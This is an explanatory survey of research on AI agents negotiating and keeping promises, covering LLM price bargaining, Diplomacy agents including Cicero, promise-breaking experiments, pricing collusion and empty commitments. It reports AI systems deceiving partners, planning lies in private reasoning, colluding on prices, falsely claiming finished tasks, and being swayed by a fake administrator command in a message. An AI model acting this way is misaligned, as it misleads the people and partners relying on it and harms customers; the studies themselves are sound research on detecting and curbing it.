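Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models haggle over the price of goods in 15,000 negotiations. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, all since superseded. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. In 400 listings, the buyer's maximum was at least as high as the seller's minimum, so some price suited both. In the other 200, no price did, so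 the right outcome was no deal.

OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then came down quickly, cutting the gap between its price and its minimum by an average of 55 per cent each round. With a minimum of $100, it would ask $304 and then about $192. It captured 77 per cent of the gains as a seller, equivalent to a price of $177 if the buyer would have paid up to $200, and it closed 96 per cent of the possible deals.

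Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it got both the lowest deal rate (86 per cent) and the smallest share of the gains (24 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded least as a seller and took 73 per cent of the gains, but it closed fewer deals than any other seller. It is hard to say which habit caused which result, because there were only five models and all of them were given a prompt that recommended aggressive opening offers.

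When a listing had no acceptable price, o3 as the buyer still got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5 per cent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. As sellers, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself mostly avoided selling at a loss.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and 14B. Training them to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled the share of the gains they captured, but they made fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1 then brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the improvement in their share. The reward differed too little between sensibly refusing a deal and accepting a bad one, so the models learned to close deals. When Lewis and colleagues tested their agents with people, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, making the agents bargain harder and reach fewer deals.

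An agent can bargain aggressively on price without having an aggressive manner. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition modeled on Axelrod's tournaments, in which people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan reported in June 2026 that the competition had covered more than 180,000 negotiations, with entrants from over 40 countries. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmer agents got better results against other AI agents. That finding is consistent with o3's success if warmth makes a partner willing to keep talking while the agent's offers stay firm.

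Several studies find that an agent's negotiation results depend heavily on the model it uses. *PieArena (2026)* compared language agents with people in 167 negotiation sessions at an elite business school and found that the best agents performed at the level of MBA students. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)*, which simulated supply contracts, more capable models captured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that lost them money. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had Claude agents trade books on behalf of the company's employees, then reran the market many times with different models and instructions. An agent's results depended more on its model than on its instructions.

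People with weaker agents may not realize what they are losing. In an earlier Anthropic market, Claude Opus 4.5 traded for some participants and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 traded for others. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the participants with Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 per cent more, but the loss can be large. In one case, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on a phone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

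Accepted offers were binding in the simulated sales, so a buyer could not agree to a price and then refuse to pay it. These experiments therefore test bargaining but provide little evidence about whether agents keep agreements.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which players constantly make agreements that nothing enforces. Seven players, each playing a European power around 1900, compete for provinces called supply centers, and a player wins by holding a majority of them. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit can belong to another player. The players talk before each turn, then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once, so a player can promise support and attack instead.

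Only one player can win outright, so the game as a whole is a conflict. But any two players have mixed motives, since both can gain at the expense of the other five.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that could play well but not communicate. The agents had trained by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers froze the trained networks and added a negotiation procedure that used the networks to simulate the next turn and estimate each player's chance of winning afterwards. They tried two negotiation protocols.

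In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible agreement is peace for one turn. During peace, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. Each agent simulates the turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if that raises its chance of winning. The agreement takes effect if both propose it.

In the Propose-Choose protocol, each agent may offer every other agent one joint plan that specifies orders for all of both players' units. Each agent then picks a single plan from those it has made or received, and two agents have an agreement only if they pick the same one. A greedy offer is therefore likely to lose to someone else's.

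The agents look for plans that a partner will accept by maximizing the product of the two players' gains over having no deal, a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose one plan would raise A's chance of winning by 6 percentage points and B's by 1, while another would raise both by 3. The products are 6 and 9, so A offers the second plan, although the first is better for A. The agents also account for the deals each player could make with others instead. If B could gain 2 points by siding with C, only B's gain beyond those 2 points counts toward the product.

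When agreements were binding, agents that negotiated joint plans won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that did not communicate, and agents that negotiated peace agreements won up to 1.56 times as often.

### Breaking agreements and punishing those who do

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements, and call these agents deviators. The simple deviator accepts agreements and then chooses its orders as though it had made none. The conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the agreement, simulates many possible orders on that assumption, and plays whichever gives it the best chance of winning. For instance, it can leave a border undefended because its partner has promised not to cross it. Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

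The researchers designed two defenses based on reciprocity. An agent with the milder one stops negotiating, for the rest of the game, with any partner that breaks an agreement. This reduced the deviators' advantage and in some line-ups removed it.

Agents with the stronger defense, called sanctioning agents, go after the offender. An ordinary agent chooses the orders that maximize its own chance of winning, Vᵢ. After player j breaks an agreement, a sanctioning agent maximizes

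Vᵢ − αVⱼ

for the rest of the game, where Vⱼ is the offender's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about lowering it. The researchers set α to 1. Suppose one set of orders would raise the agent's own chance by 2 points and leave the offender's unchanged, and another would raise its own by 1 and lower the offender's by 4. The second scores 5 against 2, so the agent gives up a point of its own to punish. Sanctioning agents keep their own agreements throughout. When they outnumbered conditional deviators, they won clearly more often than the deviators did.

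A deviator that breaks an agreement at the first small advantage suffers this punishment early, so the researchers built one that waits. Every turn, it estimates how much breaking its agreement now would raise its chance of winning, and how strong the players who could retaliate still are. It keeps every agreement until the gain exceeds one threshold and the others' strength falls below another. After that, it behaves as a conditional deviator. The researchers tuned the two thresholds by playing this agent against six sanctioning agents in more than 40,000 games per setting.

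| | Peace agreements | Joint plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements the tuned deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 | 110 |
| Wins in games where it betrayed | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over sanctioning agents in wins | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment made honesty the best strategy for most of the game, even for an agent built to cheat. The few betrayals came near the end, when the victims could no longer do much about them. Defection also returns in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and human Diplomacy players are known to save betrayals for late in the game.

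The tuned deviator still has a small advantage, so the arrangement isn't quite stable. Punishing a deviator, unlike answering defection with permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma, also requires an agent to give up some of its own chance of winning. Each agent would do better to leave the punishing to others, and sanctioning agents do it only because their designers programmed them to. Kramár and colleagues expect that agents free to keep learning might gradually stop punishing and then start to deviate. They suggest having the same players meet over several games, so that a betrayal at the end of one has consequences in the next.

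### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

These agents could exchange only formal proposals. Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, negotiated with people in English. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a planning program. The planner used the board and the conversations so far to predict every player's orders, then chose orders for Cicero and plausible orders for the player it was talking to that would suit them both. The language model wrote messages to fit those orders. Filters then removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have damaged Cicero's position.

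Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues rejected this in a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems. They pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England it would defend England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they could go ahead.

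Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. Cicero was designed to base each message on its plan at that moment. But the planner kept recalculating its moves during the turn, and nothing bound it to a plan Cicero had already told another player about. Cicero could therefore make a promise sincerely and then submit orders that broke it. Park and colleagues count keeping promises as part of honesty, and by that standard Cicero fails. The North Sea case is stronger evidence against Meta's description, because Cicero's assurance to England served a plan against England that Cicero had already discussed.

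Cicero's success seems to come from tactics rather than deception. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people in 2024. Cicero consistently outplayed the people through better tactics, but was comparatively poor at persuading and deceiving them.

### Language models at the Diplomacy board

Cicero's language model was trained on a large collection of human Diplomacy games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) showed that general-purpose models can play the full game, including the messages between players, without this training. The model being tested always played France, usually against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small Mistral model.

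To measure betrayal, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out the promises in France's messages and check them against France's next orders. They did this for eight games with each of four models. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Not to attack | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
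| To join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

The rates, averaged over games, ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi K2. The tuned deviator of Kramár and colleagues broke 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of its agreements.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would most limit their freedom. Errors in writing orders may explain at least part of this pattern. A player can keep a promise not to attack without taking any specific action, but a promise of support requires a correctly written order, and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The models in their tests gave invalid orders 6 to 14 per cent of the time, and had particular trouble with support orders. Judges also agreed only moderately about which promises had been broken. The figures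 show that these models' promises were unreliable, but not how often the models meant to deceive.

Betrayal did not clearly lead to higher scores. Kimi K2 broke the most promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, but their scores in the main benchmark, 40.6 and 39.5, were too close to tell apart. Good relations may even have limited OpenAI's o3, which scored clearly better than Kimi K2 when the players could not talk but about the same when they could. The researchers think o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

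In a separate test, copies of Mistral Small played every other power and regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better on them than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command inserted into the message changed their attitudes the most. An agent this easy to fool cannot hold its partners to an agreement, even if it is willing to punish betrayal, because a partner that betrays it can regain its trust just by talking.

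### Agreements that harm outsiders

An alliance in Diplomacy works by taking territory from other players, so cooperation among its members harms those left out. When six negotiating agents with binding joint plans played one silent agent, each negotiator won about 2.5 times as often as the silent one. If every game has a winner, the silent agent won about 6 per cent of games, compared with the 14 per cent expected if all seven players were equal.

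Markets have the same structure. Suppose two shops sell the same product, and in the usual payoff table "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means cutting it. Customers get a benefit of 10 if both prices are low, 6 if only one is, and 4 if both are high. Cooperation raises the shops' combined payoff from 2 to 6 but lowers the total including customers from 12 to 10. Tit-for-tat is an excellent strategy for the shops, and it results in what economists call collusion.

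Agents can learn to collude without communicating. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simple value-based learners that set prices in a simulated market. After a very long period of training, the learners settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one learner to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and the two then gradually returned to high prices. Naive training fails to produce this kind of reciprocity in many other social dilemmas.

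Language models need no such training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices when told to seek long-run profit, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of those instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents with higher prices showed more concern in their written plans about starting a price war.

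A high price alone doesn't prove collusion, since the sellers may have learned badly. Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, is a better test, because a rival that punishes the cut gives that seller a reason to keep prices high. But the test can miss cases, since prices close to a monopolist's can arise without any threat of punishment. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in 2024 that this happens when one seller uses a standard learning algorithm with good performance guarantees and the other then picks the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm.

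In the same year, Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed an audit that measures missed profit instead. The auditor takes the prices that a seller's rivals actually charged and checks whether the seller could have earned more by replacing some of its own prices with others. A seller that competes as well as it can has little to gain from such changes. In the example above, a shop that keeps its price high alongside a cooperating rival earns 3 when it could have earned 5, and over many periods the auditor can tell from the missed profit that the shop is not competing.

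Both methods detect cooperation, whether or not anybody would object to it. Two agents that reciprocate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma also punish defection, and each passes up a payoff of 5 in every round. To tell wanted cooperation from collusion, an evaluator also has to measure what happens to people outside the agreement. Training has to take those people into account too. Agents rewarded for the sum of the two shops' profits will learn to keep prices high. If the designer adds the customers' benefit to that sum, the total is 10 with two high prices, 11 with one and 12 with none, so agents trained the same way will learn to compete.

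## Whether language-model agents keep their promises

In Diplomacy, it is hard to tell a broken promise from a badly written order. Simpler games avoid this problem, because an agent can keep a promise just by choosing one of two words or a number from 0 to 5. Researchers also know the exact payoffs in these games, so they can calculate what an agent gains by breaking its promise.

### Measuring a broken promise

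Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, define a broken promise as an action that differs from the one the agent announced. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent intended at the time, or on whether anyone loses by it. The incentive to break the promise is the best payoff available from deviating minus the payoff from honesty, assuming that everyone else keeps their word:

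Γ = maxₐ u(a, x) − u(p, x).

Here p is the action the agent promised, x stands for the actions the others announced, u is the agent's payoff, and the maximum is taken over all actions a available to the agent.

In an example public goods game, A, B and C each start with 5 tokens. The game multiplies all contributions by 1.5 and splits the result equally, so each contributed token returns 0.5 to every player. A announces a contribution of 4, B of 5 and C of 3. If all three keep their word, they contribute 12 tokens and each gets back 6. A also keeps 1 token and ends with 7. If A instead contributes nothing, each player gets back only 4, but A keeps all 5 tokens and ends with 9. No other choice gives A more, so its incentive to break its promise is 9 − 7 = 2. B and C each end with 2 fewer tokens than if A had kept its word.

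A gives up 1 and gets back 0.5 for every promised token it contributes, so its incentive to break the promise is always half the number of tokens it promised. In a group of five, a token returns only 0.3 to each player, so the incentive rises to 0.7 per promised token.

### Promises assigned to the models

Shi and colleagues tested nine models, all since superseded: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. The models played six one-round games in groups of three to five:

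- public goods, as above
- fishing, where each player catches 0 to 5 fish and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per player
- weakest link, where each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, pays 2 per unit, and earns 3 times the lowest effort in the group
- shared bill, where diners order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the cost equally
- volunteer, where a volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1, but everyone gets −5 if nobody volunteers
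- bar, where going out pays 10 if fewer than half the group goes and −5 otherwise, and staying home pays 0

The prompt gave the model its own announcement, the others' announcements, and the goal of maximizing its own payout. On average, the models broke 56.6 per cent of their promises. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2 per cent, and Qwen3-30B the lowest, at 29.4 per cent. Group size made almost no difference to the rate.

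For comparison, an agent that ignored its own announcements would break its promise half the time in the three games with two actions and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six, because the researchers tested every possible announcement equally often. Its average would be 66.7 per cent. GPT-5 mini broke its promises at exactly that rate, and GPT-5 did so 63.9 per cent of the time. Most of the models gave their own promises little weight, at least when told to maximize their payout.

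In the public goods game, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B broke about 83 per cent of their promises. The other 17 per cent were promises to contribute nothing, so these models kept almost no promises to contribute. Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises in that game.

Breaking a promise can help everyone. Suppose three players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. One has promised to catch 2 and the other two have promised to catch 4 each. If all keep their word, they catch 10 and get nothing. If the first player catches 1 instead, the lake survives, the first player earns 1, and the others earn 4 each. The researchers therefore sorted broken promises by their effect on the agent and on the group, and calculated how often the models broke a promise in each way when the game allowed it.

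| Type of deviation | Agent's payoff | Group's outcome | How often models took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

The models were about twice as likely to take a profitable deviation when it didn't harm the group. Some of the sabotage probably came from failed attempts to free-ride or arithmetic mistakes. In fishing, for example, models sometimes caught too much and destroyed a lake that the announced catches would have preserved.

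The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In 54 per cent of cases, the reasoning either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that the agent had departed from it. GPT-5 nano announced that it would catch 1 fish, then caught 5 and explained only that the lake would survive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch none and also caught 5, but noted that the rules didn't enforce announcements.

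In Shi and colleagues' counts, four of the nine models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-30B) showed no awareness of breaking a promise in more than half of the cases where they broke one. The share ranged from 21 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 89 per cent for GPT-5 nano. The paper nevertheless concludes that most of the models broke promises without showing awareness of it. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could also have recognised that it was breaking a promise and not written this down.

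The main objection to this experiment is that the researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models make them. The assigned promises included some that no sensible player would make, and no other agent was there to rely on them. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own as well, but this doesn't follow, because a model that chooses its own promise can promise what it already means to do. It can also promise something more attractive than what it means to do, which an experiment with assigned promises cannot detect. The results could therefore overstate or understate how often models break their own promises.

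### Promises the models made themselves

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie*, the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models choose their announcements. An agent's intention when it speaks also matters, because Cicero could make a promise sincerely and then break it when its plan changed. The study had five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and what it would say. The agents then made their announcements in turn, seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions in private. After each round they rated how far they trusted one another, and they saw their own ratings when planning the next.

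The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have also superseded. Each of the 126 conditions had 20 games. In 18 conditions, all five agents were copies of one model, and the other 108 mixed two models. The table shows, for the single-model groups, the percentage of announcements that agents broke and, in brackets, the percentage of those breaches that were already in the agent's private plan.

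| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bill | 97 (100) | 98 (100) | 27 (98) |
| Bar | 49 (32) | 99 (100) | 37 (74) |
| Fishing | 74 (54) | 10 (28) | 54 (89) |
| Volunteer | 29 (4) | 66 (87) | 62 (44) |
| Public goods | 26 (92) | 88 (95) | 20 (92) |
| Weakest link | 15 (76) | 25 (75) | 0 |

No model consistently kept or broke its promises across games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in weakest link but broke most of them in volunteer. Llama 4 Maverick was the most reliable of the three in fishing and the least reliable in four of the other games, and its rate of keeping promises in the shared bill game was almost the same as GPT-5.2's. A model's promise-keeping in one game is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

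Across all three models and six games, about four-fifths of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, which usually planned and announced the same action, then switched to a different one after receiving the other agents' announcements.

The planned lies seem to contradict the finding that models often break assigned promises without mentioning them, but differences in the prompts may explain much of the discrepancy. A model given an assigned promise first saw it when choosing its action. In the companion study, the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. A written plan is also the model's own account and may not reflect what led to the action.

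The rates of broken announcements changed over the ten rounds in some games but not in others. In the shared bill game, GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of its announcements in every round, while Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of them in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent in the remaining rounds. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97 per cent to 5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 100 per cent to 8 per cent. In the volunteer game, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 per cent to 33 per cent.

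Agents that became more honest did not always become more cooperative. In the public goods game, each agent earns 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything. Claude Opus 4.6 agents became both more honest and more cooperative, and were earning 6.07 by the last round. GPT-5.2 agents were earning 5.03 by then, and had stopped breaking promises mostly by no longer promising to contribute.

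In the shared bill game, by contrast, the Llama groups broke 98 per cent of their announcements and still cooperated almost perfectly. A diner in this game gets 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one, but always gains 3.8 by switching from cheap to expensive. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. The Llama agents earned 2.99 by ordering the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one, which was more than they would have earned by keeping their word. Their trust in one another stayed close to the minimum throughout.

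### When agents read announcements differently

In mixed groups, one model's behavior could greatly reduce another's payoffs. The table shows average payoffs per round in the shared bill game when one agent joined four copies of a different model and announced first.

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick with GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
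| GPT-5.2 with Llama 4 Maverick | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Llama 4 Maverick | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues attribute these gaps to how each model interprets announcements. When the others announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, as if their announcements were binding. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama had announced. The gaps appeared in the first round and did not close. Llama did even worse when it announced last, earning 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude Opus 4.6, presumably because it had more announcements to act on.

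This explanation fits most but not all of the results. When two Llama agents played with three copies of GPT-5.2, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents only 1.53. When Llama played with its own copies, it usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which an agent that treats announcements as binding would not usually do. The researchers used each model's choices to infer how it interpreted announcements, and Llama may simply have been more willing to order the cheap dish.

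Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 came to interpret each other's announcements correctly. In the first round, both mostly announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their trust in each other, which they rated by how well announcements predicted actions, rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale even though they were not cooperating. Everyone still earned 2, the payoff of mutual defection.

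### Promises an agent cannot deliver

An agent with nothing to gain by cheating can still make a promise it cannot keep. For example, a chatbot may offer to send a reminder tomorrow, though it will usually not run again until the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if neither the agent's tools nor the system it runs on can carry it out. Such a promise is empty from the moment the agent makes it, so a developer can detect it without waiting to see what the agent does.

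Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Four small open-weight models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) had no tools and no information about when they would run. They failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies. Most failures were empty promises, but in 8.7 per cent of replies the model claimed to have already done what the user asked. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent and never falsely claimed to have done the task, although it also judged the replies.

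The rate for the small models is probably somewhat too high, because the judge sometimes misclassified a refusal or a question as a promise. Resolving every such disagreement between the judge and human readers in the models' favor would lower the rate to 31.5 per cent. The rate also depends on the mix of requests, and the models failed 26 per cent of the time on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

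Giving the small models a scheduling tool reduced their failure rate to 14.8 per cent. But some models then promised a reminder without setting it in the tool, which happened with 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed the tool. The researchers tried three remedies and compared how many percentage points each changed the failure rate with and without the scheduler.

| Remedy | No tools | With a scheduler | Added refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
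|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to use its tools or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but only by removing promises. None of the remedies reliably got the models to set the reminders they had promised.

### Who may release an agent from a promise

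The person who was owed a promise may no longer want it kept. Suppose an assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once a meeting's agenda is final, and someone then cancels the booking. The assistant should drop the promise if Alice cancels, but if a colleague does, it should check with Alice unless she or company policy has given the colleague authority to cancel. Seniority alone doesn't give the colleague that authority.

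*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in scripted workplace conversations of this kind. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model made each mistake when it had no instructions about who could cancel a promise.

| Model | Kept a promise after the person owed it cancelled | Dropped a promise, without checking, on the word of someone with no authority | Dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled |
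|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 39 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 61 | 64 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 64 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 | 58 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 28 | 17 |

Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few messages later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this after a direct cancellation, but it also accepted cancellations from colleagues. When a colleague told it outright to drop the promise, it did so 89 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 83 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful with hints and second-hand reports from colleagues, which it usually checked with the person it had made the promise to. Part of what looks like deference is forgetting, since Llama 3.1 8B dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone had (last column).

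Almost every model also let a bystander reinstate a cancelled promise. When Alice had cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8 per cent.

The two kinds of mistake need different remedies. A paragraph stating who can cancel a promise raised the share of conversations that GPT-6.1 Sol handled correctly from 50 to 81 per cent, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 35 to 63 per cent. It did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. They needed to keep a ledger, a running record of each promise and whether it still stands. The ledger cut the share of cancelled promises that Qwen3.5-9B carried out from 67 to 6 per cent, counting cancellations by people Alice had authorized.

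But a model with a ledger and no rule also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, and then followed those records. Models did best with both the ledger and the rule. GPT-6 Luna handled 49 per cent of conversations correctly with the rule alone and 83 per cent with both, although the smallest models gained only about 4 to 8 percentage points.

### What would make promises hold

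A ledger helps an agent that loses track of its promises, but not one that plans to break them. The obvious remedy is to reward the agent during training for keeping its word. Nobody appears to have tried this with language models in mixed-motive games. Shi and colleagues leave penalties for broken announcements to future work. Piche and colleagues come closest, with Qwen2.5-7B agents that learned to exchange messages, share coins and act greedily toward greedy partners. The reward came only from the coins and did not depend on whether an agent did what it had said.

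In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, an agent gains at most 2 by defecting, so a penalty above 2 for breaking a promise to cooperate makes keeping it the better choice. In the three-player public goods game, the penalty has to exceed half a token for every token promised.

However, the agent can avoid the penalty by announcing that it will defect. GPT-5.2 shifted toward doing this in the public goods game even without a penalty, and rewarding honesty alone could well produce more agents that do the same. An agent has a reason to promise cooperation only if its partner responds to the promise. If B cooperates when A promises to and defects otherwise, A gets 3 by making the promise and keeping it, and 1 by honestly announcing defection. An agent trained this way would therefore need partners that believe its promises and have a reason to.

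Training would also have to identify promises in ordinary conversation, where agents can mislead without making any. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents gathered resources and talked freely, with no required announcements. When these agents planned to deceive, they did so by withholding what they knew. A penalty for broken promises would not cover this kind of deception and might encourage it.

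Communication alone has a more limited effect. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models exchange a sentence before each round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.3 8B, Falcon 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and each played in six social settings, such as business or international relations.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), messages made behavior steadier in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and setting, and significantly less steady in none. With a neutral description of the game, the cooperation rate of the Qwen agents typically strayed 37 percentage points from a smooth trend without messages and 6 points with them. But the measure ignores the level of cooperation, so a pair that settles into constant defection counts as perfectly steady. It also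 doesn't compare what the agents said with what they did. The added steadiness might not depend on what the messages said, so the paper treats the effect of a message's content and the effect of any added text as separate hypotheses.

Whether communication helps cooperation seems to depend on whether the speaker is honest and how the listener can respond to a lie. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports that communication strengthens the disposition set by an agent's prompt. Honest agents used messages to coordinate and to recover from accidental defections, while deceptive agents used them to conceal continued cheating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, victims stopped cooperating with the liars, and selection then removed deceptive agents from the population. In a public goods game, victims could not withhold benefits from one player without withholding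 them from everyone, so lying remained advantageous.

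## Predicting whether a partner will defect

A language model that keeps its promises in one game may break most of them in another. An agent therefore has to estimate what its partner will do before it cooperates, ships goods or signs a deal, relying mainly on what the partner has done so far.

Whether a partner defects depends on its payoffs, its patience, its strategy and when it expects the interaction to end. A partner may gain more from defecting than the agent assumes, or care too little about later rounds for punishment to deter it.

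The agent sees only the partner's moves, and different causes can produce the same move. An impatient partner defects now, and so does a patient one that thinks the game is about to end. The prospect of more rounds would get the patient partner to cooperate again, but not the impatient one. Similarly, as long as the agent cooperates, it can't distinguish a partner that always cooperates from one that plays tit-for-tat.

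### Why good conduct can be weak evidence

Under Bayes' rule, an observation changes an estimate only if some kinds of partner are more likely than others to produce it. Suppose 20 per cent of partners are betrayers that cooperate when little is at stake and defect when a lot is, and the other 80 per cent always cooperate. An agent completes ten small deals with a new partner without trouble. Both kinds of partner were certain to behave well in those deals, so the probability that this one is a betrayer is

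(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2,

the same as before the first deal.

Ten successes are strong evidence that a partner is not careless. If the 20 per cent were instead careless partners that defected at random half the time, only one in 1,024 of them would complete ten deals without defecting, and the probability of facing a careless partner would fall to about 0.02 per cent.

A perfect record can be evidence that a partner will defect. Suppose 20 per cent of partners are betrayers who take care never to fail in small deals, while honest partners fail by accident in one small deal out of twenty. An honest partner then completes all ten of ten small deals only 60 per cent of the time, so a perfect record raises the probability that a partner is a betrayer from 20 to 29 per cent.

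### Selfish players that build trust

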